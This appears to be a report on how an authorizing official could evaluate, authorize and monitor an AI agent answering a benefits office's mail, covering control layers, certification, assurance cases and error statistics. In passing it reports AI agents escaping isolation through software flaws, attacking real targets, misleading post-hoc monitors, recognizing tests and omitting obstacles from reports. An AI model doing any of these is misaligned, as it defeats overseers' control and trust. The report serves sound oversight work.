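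A model's reasoning can mislead monitors even when the model isn't trying to evade them. Anthropic ran its new monitors on the transcripts of its three main incidents. The monitors that read the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and nobody was at risk. Monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic already knew what had happened when it ran these tests, so the monitors may do less well on new kinds of misconduct.

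### What a security certificate leaves out

Alignment evaluations and security certification test different things, so a system can be certified as secure even if its model behaves badly. The dispute over Grok, a family of models from Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example. xAI wants a FedRAMP High authorization for its government product, with the Department of Agriculture as sponsor. To get it, xAI will have to meet more than 400 security controls and pass an outside assessment, according to FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization*.

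More than 30 civic and public interest groups have urged the government to bar Grok, citing racist, conspiratorial and sexually exploitative outputs. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution objects to Grok's political bias and expects that authorizing it would undermine public trust in the government's adoption of AI.

xAI could meet all 400 controls and the critics could still be right about the outputs. Equally, a model that never wrote an offensive word could run on a server that leaks claimants' letters. Wirtschafter's worry about trust is reasonable, because many people will read the certificate as general approval. But if FedRAMP refused a certificate because of a model's opinions, agencies would find it harder to know what its certificates mean. An agency can judge conduct better when it decides on a particular use, with the tests and impact assessment that OMB requires.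 A benefits office that rents a certified service therefore still has to test the replies its claimants would receive.

### Outside checks on developers

Most evidence about a model's behaviour comes from the company that sells it. In October 2026, METR reviewed one company's evidence in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

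METR's verdict concerns catastrophic harm, which is far more serious than a misdirected case record, so it does not transfer to the mail agent. METR's reasons are more useful to an official. If a risk is low because a model's capabilities are limited, it may not be low for the next model. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An official who had only the public version would probably have overestimated the monitoring.

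Outside reviewers work under constraints too. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It also acknowledges having kept in mind while drafting that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stands by its conclusions.

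The White House has obtained a broader promise from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise follows from a voluntary accord they signed in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. An audit of a developer would not cover the benefits office's prompt or connectors. But if the auditors examine questions the office cannot answer itself, such as who can alter the model's weights, and the developer shares the findings, the audit could help answer those questions.

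### Whether good controls make the model's conduct irrelevant

If outside controls hold no matter what the model outputs, an official might decide to ignore alignment results. The 2026 cases strongly support this position. Willison found it entirely unsurprising that UK AISI's agents attacked real targets, given the open internet connection and the disabled filters. Anthropic believes that its own incidents would not have occurred if the isolation had worked as intended. Controls are also easier to verify than alignment, because a script can test a narrow connector thoroughly, but nobody can try every situation in which a model might misbehave.

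The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence against ignoring the model. OpenAI had isolation, network controls and monitoring, but its agents found previously unknown flaws in the software the isolation depended on. OpenAI concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust. Help Net Security reports that UK AISI expects that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models get better at escaping. An assessor tests the ways around a control that people have thought of, but a capable model may look for others every time it runs. The model's dispositions affect how often it will look, so they are evidence about the risk even after every control has passed its tests.

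An official cannot rely heavily on model alignment evaluations as evidence. One of Anthropic's internal research models stopped an attack when it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

How much the model's dispositions matter depends mainly on what the agent can reach. OpenAI's agents could run their own programs, install software and work for long periods. The mail agent can send the payment connector only two numbers, so for bank details the connector's test results matter much more than the model's alignment results. If the office later allowed the agent to run code, perhaps to read claimants' spreadsheets, evidence that the model tends to probe its surroundings could be a reason to refuse authorization.

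The model's behaviour also matters where no control can properly check the output. For example, a reply with a false deadline can still go to the right address, contain one claim number and break none of the connector's rules.

### Which model-level results an official can use

| Result | Useful for | Does not justify |
|---|---|---|
| Testers saw the model act outside its task | Writing a similar test for the mail agent, and checking that an outside control would stop the action | An estimate of how often it will happen with real letters |
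| Testers saw no misconduct in many runs | Choosing between two models that faced the same test | Removing or loosening a control |
| The model tried to get around restrictions | Deciding how strong the isolation must be and which tools to withhold | A forecast that it will defeat the office's controls |
| The model often recognized tests | Giving less weight to its good results | A precise correction to its scores |
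| An outside body reviewed the developer's evidence | Judging whether the developer's methods would find a problem | Approval of the office's own system |

Observed misconduct is usually more useful to an official than a clean result, because it proves the behaviour is possible and gives the office something specific to test. For example, OpenAI found in two tests that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, but the mail agent does not have those instructions. If the office planned to use this model, it could take 100 test letters, remove the case record behind each one, and count how often the agent reports the missing record and how often it writes a reply anyway.

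## From test results to a decision to accept risk

The benefits office now has scripted tests of its connectors, failure rates with upper bounds, a red-team report and the provider's alignment evaluations. These results alone are not enough for an authorizing official to decide whether to accept the risk. They measure different things. For example, one result shows that a connector refused every wrong address, while another puts an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of wrong deadlines. Someone has to explain how the results fit together and what they leave out.

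### The argument behind the evidence

An assurance case supplies that explanation. It is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that makers of safety-critical systems have used such cases to support certification for more than fifty years.

The writer starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until a test result or a document can support each one. The writer also records the context, such as the version and the use, and the assumptions that the argument needs but does not prove. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most common way of drawing these arguments, a hollow diamond marks a claim that still needs work.

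Suppose the office asks for a limited start, in which the agent would answer up to 200 letters a day for 60 days, all general questions from existing claimants, such as when an appeal is due. The official set three limits before testing: no disclosure of other people's details, no change to bank details, and a wrong deadline or entitlement in at most one reply in 1,000, provided the office can correct the error. The top claim is that the agent will stay within these limits for the 60 days.

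| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Replies go only to the claimant | The connector refused every other address | The address on file is current |
| Replies contain nothing about other people | Each run opens one record, and the harness removes the fields about other people | Such details appear only in those fields |
| Fewer than one reply in 1,000 gives a wrong deadline or entitlement | 2,995 letters drawn at random from last year's mail, with no failure found | New letters resemble the old ones, and the graders recognize a wrong deadline |
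| The office can put a wrong deadline right | A signed rule to honour any deadline a reply states | The law allows this |
| The agent cannot change bank details | The payment system refused the assessor's test request | Nobody switches the function on |

### How a reviewer attacks the case

Yu and colleagues describe Tim Kelly's four-stage review method, which the notation's standard uses. The reviewer works out what the argument is, checks its form, checks that it contains enough information to be judged, and then tries to defeat it.

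A rebuttal presents evidence that a claim is false. For example, the reviewer reads twenty case records and finds a caseworker's note that names the town where a claimant's former partner now lives. The harness does not remove notes, and in a test run the town appears in a reply. The second claim is therefore false, and the office has to withhold the notes from the model.

An undercutting attack breaks the link between a claim and its evidence, although the claim may still be true. If appeal deadlines changed in April and every test letter dates from before then, the 2,995 clean runs are weak evidence that the agent will give the new deadlines, and the office needs new tests.

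The reviewer can also challenge an assumption, such as that claimants' addresses are current. If one address in 200 is out of date, the connector will send one reply a day to a claimant's former home while working as designed. No test of the connector would expose this. Staff who answer letters by hand have the same problem, so it is a reason to check addresses and only a weak reason to reject the agent.

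A short safety case makes these attacks easier. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 documents, according to Yu and colleagues. Reviewers of long cases may have to search for the argument, and some comment mainly on the presentation. When Yu and colleagues tried four language models from 2024 and 2025 as reviewers, the models found some real faults but also invented problems and made generic comments, so people still had to refine the reviews. Newer models may do better, but someone answerable to the official should still decide which objections matter.

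### Adding up the layers

The case for the 60-day trial relies mostly on outside controls. At full volume, the office might rely instead on several imperfect safeguards in a row. Suppose the model writes a seriously wrong reply to 1% of the 2,000 daily messages. An AI filter misses 10% of those, and a member of staff who reads every remaining reply misses 20% of the errors that are left:

2,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.4 failures a day

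That is two failures every five days. The calculation is correct only if the 20% applies to errors that have already got past the filter. An office is more likely to measure its reviewers on errors of all kinds and then assume that the two safeguards miss errors independently.

The filter and the reviewer may well miss the same errors. A fluent reply with a plausible but wrong deadline is hard for both to spot. If the reviewer misses 80% of what the filter missed, 1.6 failures a day get through. The reviewer's overall score may not show this overlap. The table breaks down the model's 20 daily errors and shows how many the reviewer would miss if shown all of them.

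| | Of the 18 the filter catches | Of the 2 the filter misses | Reviewer's overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 3.6 | 0.4 | 20% |
| Shared blind spots | 2.4 | 1.6 | 20% |

An overall miss rate of 20% could mean anywhere from zero to two failures a day. The office can narrow this range by testing the layers in sequence. It could write 500 wrong replies, run them through the filter and put the 50 or so that pass into the reviewers' queue. If staff miss 10 of 50, the estimated miss rate for these replies is 20%, with an upper confidence bound of about 32%, or 0.6 failures a day.

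The other two factors are estimates too. If the office multiplies three 95% bounds, it can be sure of only 85% confidence in the product, because each bound has a 5% chance of being too low. To be sure of 95% overall, it would need about 98.3% confidence in each bound.

Staff would also have to read about 1,980 replies a day to find two bad ones, which would take 99 hours at three minutes each. Reviewers who find an error once in 1,000 replies will probably read less carefully than they did in a test with many planted errors. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing what reviewers catch under a real workload with what they catch when they have enough time.

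Replacing the filter with a different kind of safeguard may achieve more than improving it. Reid and colleagues warn that an AI judge can make the same errors as the system it judges. This danger is greater if the filter and the agent use the same model. Removing other people's details from the record does not require either model to detect anything.

### The assume-guarantee proposal

An assume-guarantee contract states the conditions a layer of protection depends on and how likely the layer is to deliver a stated result when those conditions hold. Bensalem and colleagues propose three such layers for agents. The user layer checks a plan against the instructions, the rules and the requester's authority before the agent observes anything. The operational layer checks whether the system may act in the current situation. The functional layer checks the action as it happens.

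In the example, a robot in a care home has orders to visit three rooms. The user layer rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours, the operational layer blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way, and the functional layer halts the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer after the first assumes what the previous layer guarantees.

The robot is safe only if all three guarantees hold. If they hold with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

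P(safe) ≥ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, the robot is safe in at least 77% of runs. This bound does not assume independence, because the three failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8% affect at most 23% of runs even if no two failures coincide. The bound can also help decide which layer to improve. If the operational layer falls from 0.90 to 0.75, the bound drops to 62%, and raising both other layers to 0.99 increases it only to 73%.

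Some of the paper's other figures are wrong or inconsistent. The paper presents 0.830 as a lower bound, but the formula behind it, which adds back the chance that pairs of layers fail together, gives an upper bound. The exact figure on the same inputs is 0.826. The paper also multiplies 0.95 by 0.94 and 0.96, the chances that the later layers hold once the earlier ones have, and gets 0.857. This calculation should also give the exact figure, but its inputs conflict with those used for 0.826. If the first two layers fail together in 2% of runs, the second factor should be about 0.916 instead of 0.94.

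Overlapping failures make the robot safer but make the office's filter and reviewer less effective. The robot's layers do different jobs and all must work, so fewer runs are unsafe when the failures fall in the same runs. With complete overlap, the robot would be safe in 90% of runs. The filter and the reviewer do the same job, and either can stop an error, so complete overlap is the worst case and lets two failures a day through. An official who reads that failures are correlated has to find out whether the system needs every layer to work or only one.

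For the mail agent, three layers that each hold for 99.9% of letters would allow up to six failures a day. To limit failures to one in 10,000 letters, the office could allow each layer to fail on one in 30,000. Showing this by sampling takes about 90,000 letters per layer with no failures, or 45 days of mail. For layers that consist of outside controls, scripted tests can largely replace sampling.

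The contracts are only useful if the office can check their assumptions. The user layer assumes that an authorized person made the request, but anyone can write to a benefits office. Under the strict reading, a false assumption voids the guarantee. Bensalem and colleagues suggest that a violation should weaken a guarantee only in proportion to its size, but this requires a way to measure how far apart two meanings are, which nobody has yet. The office could choose an assumption that software can check, such as that the claim number and date of birth match a record, but a fraudster who knows both would still satisfy it.

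The probabilities are also difficult to estimate. Each step an agent takes depends on earlier steps, so the usual statistics for independent trials do not apply. Bensalem and colleagues know of no method that solves the whole problem, and they call their formulas "a principled certification target rather than deployable certificates". The problem is smaller for the mail agent, because the office can treat each letter, rather than each step, as one trial and draw the letters at random. But if notes in the agent's memory carry over from one letter to the next, the trials are no longer independent.

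### Turning a rate into a decision

The agent would cause 24 failures in 60 days at a rate of 0.4 a day, or 96 at 1.6 a day. Whether an official can accept either number depends on what happens to the people affected. The guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies in May 2026, recommends rating each kind of action by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

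| Failure | Harm | Can the office undo it? | A reasonable decision on 24 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful reply | A wasted week and a second letter | Yes | Accept |
| Wrong appeal deadline | A lost appeal and perhaps months of income | Usually, if it honours the deadline | Accept only with a working correction procedure |
| Payment sent to a stranger | No money for rent | Partly, by paying again | Refuse unless someone approves each change |
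| Address of a person in hiding | Possible violence | No | Refuse, and remove the address from the record |

An average also doesn't show how failures cluster. Reid and colleagues point out that many copies of an agent share the same flaws, so one fault can repeat on a scale that a team of people would rarely match. If the prompt contains an outdated benefit rate, everyone who asks about the rate gets the wrong answer. At 100 such letters a day, an error that goes unnoticed for three days reaches 300 people. The official should therefore ask how many people one fault could reach before someone stops the agent. A daily limit on letters is a simple way to lower that number.

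Refusing the agent also has risks. Suppose staff make the same kind of serious error in one reply out of 2,000, which is one a day, and claimants wait three weeks for an answer. At 0.4 failures a day, the agent is safer and faster than staff, but at 1.6 it is faster and makes serious errors more often. The decision could depend on whether the filter and the reviewer miss the same errors. An office that has never measured its own staff's error rate cannot make this comparison. Totals do not settle every case, because quicker answers for thousands of claimants are a poor justification for exposing one person's hiding place.

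In *AI-GRACE*, a method for deciding on agent deployments, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) recommend comparing each proposal with a credible alternative, such as conventional automation or a service run by people. In their fictional example of a bank's assistant, the quality of service must not fall, and the cost of each resolved request, including failed attempts and corrections, must not rise. The allied agencies go further and suggest removing low-value processes before automating them. If hundreds of letters a day only ask whether an earlier letter arrived, an automatic receipt would prevent most of them without a model.

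### Authorize, authorize with conditions, or deny

Full authorization would let the agent do everything the office proposed, at full volume and under ordinary monitoring. The evidence does not support that yet, because most of it concerns general questions and the payment function has never handled real requests.

Denial is right when a failure would be serious and irreversible and neither a test nor an outside control limits it. A useful denial includes the conditions for changing the decision. In Cuneo and colleagues' bank example, the decision allows engineering and testing but no deployment, because several necessary safeguards are missing or nobody has shown that they work with the assistant.

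The official can accept part of a proposal by attaching conditions. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), which proposes a licensing scheme for AI systems, gives extra logging, a human veto and earlier reassessment as typical conditions. It scores a system on five dimensions and requires a minimum on each, so excellent logs cannot make up for a weak off switch. This principle is sound, but the scoring needs work because, as written, a higher risk score helps a system pass unless higher scores mean lower risk.

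Saparning also wants conditions that software can check. "Staff will exercise appropriate oversight" would fail that test, because nobody could show that the office had broken it. For the 60-day trial, the official might sign these:

1. Mailroom staff choose the letters, which must be general questions from existing claimants in English or Spanish.
2. The harness stops after 200 letters a day.
3. The agent has no credentials for the payment system.
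4. The harness withholds caseworkers' notes and other people's details from the model.
5. A member of staff reads every reply before it leaves, and nobody reads more than 70 a day.
6. The office plants two wrong replies a day in the review queue. If staff miss more than 12 out of 40, the limit falls to 100 letters a day.
7. The agent stops if a reply reveals another person's details, or if staff find five wrong deadlines or entitlements in a week. Only the authorizing official can restart it.
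8. The office honours any deadline that a reply states.
9. The authorization covers the tested model, prompt and tools, and ends after 60 days.

Staff choose the letters because the agent's own sorting would be a model-dependent control. The limit of 70 follows a suggestion by Reid and colleagues to cap each reviewer's workload and slow the agent when the queue exceeds the cap.

The stopping rule has to fit the error rate the official has accepted. If one reply in 1,000 gives a wrong deadline or entitlement, 200 letters a day will produce 1.4 such errors a week on average. A rule that stopped the agent after two errors in a week would trigger in about 41% of weeks, even though the error rate had not changed. A rule that stopped it after five would give a false alarm in about 1.4% of weeks, with a 12% chance of at least one over the whole trial. If the true error rate were ten times higher,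 the five-error rule would almost certainly stop the agent in the first week.

### Agents whose actions nobody can list

The mail agent is fairly easy to confine because it has only three tools. Suppose the head of correspondence asks for a digital caseworker that would work on claims for weeks at a time, write to employers, run code on spreadsheets and decide for itself what to do next. Reid and colleagues observe that assessors conventionally expect a full list of a system's activities, and that many agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not authorize behaviour they cannot describe.

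The allied agencies take the most cautious position, which is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would clearly rule out the digital caseworker. Applied strictly, it would also rule out the mail agent, since even a general question can arrive in a letter full of medical details. It would still allow something like an assistant that answers questions about opening hours on a public website.

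But the same guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions and special credentials for privileged ones, which an agent limited to harmless tasks would hardly need. It also advises organizations to begin with low-risk tasks and extend an agent's independence in stages. The restriction is therefore most plausibly a starting point while standards mature. An official who authorizes the mail trial should still record why the case for it is strong enough to justify departing from the advice.

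Another answer is to narrow the agent until ordinary assessment works. Reid and colleagues describe this as the usual way to get a system approved, and the companies they consulted mostly do it with customer-facing agents. It suits the mail agent well because, with one record per letter, one permitted recipient and no payments, an assessor can list every action the agent can take. The assessor still can't list everything a reply might contain, so the office needs sampling or standard replies. Unusual letters also go back to staff. Narrowing the digital caseworker would remove the freedom that made it attractive, and the office would end up with several small agents instead.

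Officials could also approve plans instead of agents. Reid and colleagues raise this as a possibility, and in one of Tuan and Sanyal's four levels of autonomy, a person approves each plan before the agent carries it out. For the mail agent, this would mean reviewing 2,000 plans a day, which would take 33 hours at one minute each. Most plans would look alike, and a plan to "reply with the appeal deadline" does not show whether the deadline will be correct. Approving plans makes more sense for rare, large jobs. If the digital caseworker proposed to correct 400 addresses after a data error, an official could examine that one plan properly. The harness would then have to prevent the agent from departing from it.

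The last option in Reid and colleagues' report is to treat an agent like an apprentice and extend its duties as its record grows. The trial would provide such a record, but a short one. If staff found no disclosure in 12,000 letters, the upper bound on the disclosure rate would be about 0.025%, which at full volume could mean one disclosure every two days. Mailroom staff chose the letters, so the difficult ones are missing. Cuneo and colleagues point out that a clean record is informative only if someone would have noticed a failure.

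An agent differs from an apprentice in other ways too. An apprentice who handles general letters carefully for a year will probably be careful with bank details, but an agent's record on one task is weak evidence about another. Reid and colleagues add that an AI system cannot be punished or held answerable, so its supervisor has less to rely on. A good record with letters is a good reason to raise the agent's limit from 200 letters to 400, but it does little to justify switching on payments.

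Cuneo and colleagues propose an operating envelope, a written statement of what the agent may do, much like Tuan and Sanyal's. It also sets the approvals required, the limits on time and resources, and the conditions for handing work to a person or withdrawing permission. A level from 0 to 4 summarizes how independently the agent may act:

| Level | What the agent may do | In the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
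| 0 | Find and summarize information | Summarize appeals for staff |
| 1 | Recommend an action that a person carries out | Suggest which team should take a letter |
| 2 | Act after a person approves each consequential action | File bank changes; send replies during the trial |
| 3 | Carry out a defined kind of action without individual approval | Send general replies after a successful trial |
| 4 | Coordinate broader tasks under supervision | Nothing |

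Different actions can have different levels, which is more useful than one label for the whole agent. Cuneo and colleagues also distinguish safeguards that exist from those shown to work for the use in question. For example, the office's cloud platform might count as sufficient for hosting the harness, while the limits on bank requests would remain "not yet demonstrated" until the assessor tested them on the office's own system.

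But an envelope is only a specification. The harness can enforce "one record per letter" but not "state the correct deadline", which still needs tests. The digital caseworker's envelope could specify which employers the caseworker may write to and how often, but this would not make the content of its letters any more predictable. Tuan and Sanyal require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy, which is sensible but leaves open how many scenarios are enough. Cuneo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their method improves decisions.

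The office can start the mail agent with a narrow scope and a written envelope, then use the agent's growing record to justify later extensions. None of the five positions justifies authorizing the digital caseworker as proposed. The defensible answer is to deny authorization and invite the office to submit the caseworker's tasks one at a time.

### When the accepted risk comes about

Suppose the trial goes ahead, and a claimant misses an appeal because a reply gave the wrong date and the reviewer did not notice. The agent cannot be held accountable for this. Reid and colleagues want a named party to be accountable for each agent's actions, the process it carries out and the limits on it. They recommend assigning these duties to roles in advance, because a long chain of actions may contain no single decisive mistake to find afterwards.

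The authorizing official is accountable for judging that this risk was tolerable. The official expected a few such errors, so the failure does not prove that the decision was wrong if the agency's records show sound evidence, a realistic error rate and conditions that worked. The official who signed the impact assessment is accountable for judging that the use was worth its effects on claimants. The system owner is accountable for keeping to the conditions and correcting the error, and the assessor is accountable for the accuracy of the tests.

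If the official accepted that staff would miss 20% of errors, an honest miss is part of the accepted risk, and the reviewer should not be blamed for it. The reviewer is at fault only for conduct outside that risk, such as approving replies without opening them. A manager who broke the fifth condition by giving one person 150 replies a day would be more at fault than the person who missed the error.

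An organization that buys its model from a vendor keeps the responsibility. Tuan and Sanyal describe a Vietnamese bank that is legally liable for a missed match with a sanctions list, even if a vendor supplied the agent. The benefits office may have a legal claim against its provider for a broken promise, such as an unannounced model change, but it still has to deal with its own claimant. Benefits and privacy law determines whether she can demand compensation. The official accepts the risk on behalf of the agency by signing, but the claimant never agreed to it, so the promise to honour a wrong deadline belongs in the conditions.

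Responsibility shifts if the actual risk was not the one the official accepted. Suppose the agent later runs at full volume with the filter and the reviewer, based on a package with an estimate of 0.4 failures a day, but 1.6 occur because both safeguards miss the same errors. If the package presented it as fact that the safeguards fail independently, the people who prepared and checked the package misled the official. If it listed this as an untested assumption, the official accepted the risk knowing that the assumption might be wrong.

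## Keeping an authorization valid as the agent changes

Suppose the 60-day trial goes well, and the official authorizes the mail agent to answer general questions at full volume, up to 2,000 letters a day, without staff reading each reply. That authorization might run for years. In that time the office will rewrite the prompt, the provider will replace the model, and the agent's memory will fill up.

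A test result is still a true record after such a change, but it may no longer describe the agent in use. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, calls evidence valid if it is authentic and current, and applicable if the conditions it assumed still hold. The office's test of 2,995 letters can be valid and yet not apply to a model released after the test.

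### What each change calls into question

| Change | What to retest | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Every model-dependent control, the old attacks and some new ones | Authorizing official |
| Edited prompt | A random sample of all letters, because one sentence can affect unrelated replies | System owner for minor edits the official has agreed to in advance, otherwise the official |
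| New tool | The connector, and what the agent can do by combining the tool with the others | Authorizing official |
| Wider permissions | The outside controls at their new limits, and the harm one fault could now do | Authorizing official |
| Accumulated memory | The same letters with an empty memory and with a copy of the real one | System owner, or the official if results differ |
| New users, such as people appealing a decision | A fresh random sample of their mail | Authorizing official, and whoever signed the impact assessment |

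A new tool can defeat the purpose of an existing control, even if the control still passes its own test. If the office adds a web search, the mail connector will still block every outside address, but the agent could send out a claimant's details in a search query.

Some changes happen outside the system. If Parliament or Congress changes an appeal deadline, an agent that nobody has modified will start giving wrong answers.

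At three minutes each, checking 2,995 replies by hand takes about 150 hours, which is too long for the office to repeat every time it changes the model. It can check deadlines faster by running the old and new models on the same letters and using a script to compare the dates in the replies. If the staff have already confirmed the old model's dates and the new model gives the same date in 2,950 replies, they need to read only the other 45. The method works for facts that a script can extract. It does not work if engineers have used the letters to tune the new prompt, and it would miss a reply that has the right date but also reveals something about a former partner.

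### Does a new model need a new authorization?

DoD typically requires no new authorization when a model is added to a system, but a change in the system's risk posture should lead to one. The security team has to check that the new model brings no unacceptable risk, and it should scan for vulnerabilities whenever it adds a model.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its rented model with the provider's newer one. The office can't tell whether the risk has changed until it repeats the tests of the model-dependent controls. Even if the scan of the harness finds nothing and the connectors refuse the same requests as before, the new model could be worse at noticing that a case record is missing, as one of OpenAI's models was in November 2026, and write a confident reply anyway. A team that starts from "typically no new authorization" may see no reason to repeat the tests.

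The rule is sound for the parts of the agent that outside controls protect. For the rest, the office should treat every new model as a possible change in risk and retest first. If the upper bound on the rate of wrong deadlines is still below 0.1% and the attackers find nothing new, the official can confirm the existing authorization in a short memo, so the rule still reduces paperwork.

### Certification by indicators

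With a hosted model, the provider makes many of the changes, and the office depends on FedRAMP's rules to hear about them. FedRAMP's older process, Rev5, relies on long written descriptions of controls. The newer process, 20x, began in March 2025 and is now open to all providers, as FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June. FedRAMP will stop taking new Rev5 applications after June 11, 2027.

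Under 20x, a provider supplies measurements for a list of Key Security Indicators. Each indicator describes an outcome and corresponds to several controls in NIST's catalogue. For example, one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that the provider persistently reviews whether its security training is effective. A Rev5 provider could meet the related controls with a paragraph about its training programme, but a 20x provider has to show results, which software checks automatically where possible.

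Providers still need an independent assessment every year, and from January 1, 2027 it must include every indicator, according to EconoTimes' *FedRAMP Lists Perplexity's Platform as Class C Certified* (2026). Current figures also help only with what they measure. An indicator about training or logging can be updated hourly without showing whether a model states the right appeal deadline.

### What Perplexity's certification covers

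On November 2, 2026, FedRAMP announced the first full 20x certification in Class C, the class closest to the old "moderate" level. It went to the Enterprise and API Platform of Perplexity, an AI search company. Agencies were already using the product under a limited pilot certification, and it was the first service to meet all the final Class C rules, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* (2026). Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that nearly 100 other products have entered the process.

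The certification covers the security of the cloud service and is not an authorization to operate (ATO). Since May, FedRAMP (2026) has called its approvals "certifications" instead of "authorizations", which should reduce the confusion. Its marketplace counts agencies' authorization letters separately, and the entry for the pilot version of ChatGPT, for example, shows one letter. Will reports that the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture may use Perplexity's platform, but a benefits office would need its own official to sign an authorization.

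The certificate also does not show that the answers are correct, or that an agent built on the platform stays within its task. According to FedScoop, Perplexity's platform uses language models from other companies, so a customer has to find out which companies receive the customer's data. Since November 2, product pages in the marketplace have listed the outside resources each service relies on and marked those that lack their own certification. An office that rated its system "high" could not rely on Class C, and no service yet holds a 20x certification for that level.

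### When the provider changes the model

FedRAMP used to require 30 days' notice before any significant change, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) now sorts changes into three classes:

| Class | Notice to agencies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | None | Normal fixes in a regular development cycle |
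| Adaptive | Within 10 business days after the change | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services |
| Transformative | 30 business days before, again 10 business days before, and twice afterwards | A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, such as one that trains on it |

In these examples, the class of an AI change depends on what happens to federal data, not on how the model behaves. A new model that gives wrong deadlines three times as often could be classed as an adaptive change. If the provider kept the same product name, the mail agent might answer 28,000 letters with the new model in the two weeks before the notice was due. The rules do not specify how to treat an adjustment to an existing model, so a provider could plausibly call it a normal fix and give no notice. Sending data to another company's model would probably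 be transformative, since the examples include integrating a new third-party service.

The rules make sense for a cloud service with hundreds of customers, most of whom want improvements quickly. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) stresses that providers still need strict change management. But the office needs more than the minimum, so its contract should name a fixed model version and require the provider to give notice before retiring it and to keep the old and new versions available together long enough to compare them. On January 1, 2027, the rules become compulsory, with a grace period, for providers that already hold a certificate. Until then, the contract may be the office's only protection.

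### Monitoring as measurement

Even with a good contract, the office will not learn of every change, so it has to measure the agent's behaviour while the agent is running. DoD considers being able to monitor an AI system's performance and security to be of the utmost importance, but leaves others to set standards for how often to monitor and what level of performance is acceptable.

Besides what the harness already logs, the office needs to record which versions of the prompt, permission rules and memory were in use for each reply. Otherwise, staff who notice more errors in March cannot tell whether the increase began with the new prompt or the new model.

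Next, software should pick 200 of each day's replies at random for staff to check, which takes about ten hours at three minutes each. The draw has to come after the agent has written the replies, so that it can't tell which ones staff will check. Checking suspicious cases, such as runs with unusually many searches or letters that led to a complaint, is also a good way to find faults. But the office must leave these cases out of the failure rate, because it chose them for looking bad.

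Having staff read a fixed number of replies is safer than having them read a fixed share. DoD warns that attackers can flood a system with inputs to make monitoring more expensive. If staff had to read a tenth of all replies, 20,000 junk letters would give them 2,000 more to read. With a fixed number, junk could crowd ordinary mail out of the sample, so the office would want to sample ordinary mail separately.

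### An alarm threshold for the mail agent

The official has accepted that one reply in 1,000 may give a wrong deadline or entitlement. At that rate, staff will find an average of 0.2 errors a day in their sample of 200. Suppose the office wants to know quickly if the rate rises to five in 1,000, at which staff would find an average of one a day.

A single bad day proves little, and a weekly count can split a cluster of errors between two weeks. A cumulative sum chart, a method from factory quality control, avoids both problems by keeping a running total:

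new total = max(0, old total + errors found today − *k*)

The daily deduction *k* lies between the two error counts, and the standard formula for rare events gives

*k* = (1 − 0.2) / ln(1 / 0.2) ≈ 0.5

While the agent performs as expected, the deduction usually brings the total back to zero. If the error rate rises, the total climbs. Suppose the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. If staff find one error on Monday, two on Tuesday, none on Wednesday and two on Thursday, the daily totals are 0.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 3.0, so the alarm sounds on Thursday. The table shows the average time until the alarm sounds, starting from a total of zero.

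| True error rate | Average time to an alarm | Wrong replies sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (accepted) | 641 days, a false alarm | Within the accepted rate |
| 0.2% | 50 days | About 200 |
| 0.5% | 6 days | About 64 |
| 1% | 3 days | About 54 |

One false alarm every 21 months is acceptable, but the delay in detecting a doubled error rate is harder to accept. The office can shorten it only by checking more replies or tolerating more false alarms. If reviewers miss a fifth of the errors, every real increase also takes longer to detect. The office should keep planting wrong replies to measure how many errors reviewers miss, and leave them out of the total.

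When the alarm sounds, the harness could hold each reply until a staff member has read it, while the owner looks for the cause. The agent may not have become worse, but reading the replies for a few days would do much less harm than sending another 60 wrong deadlines.

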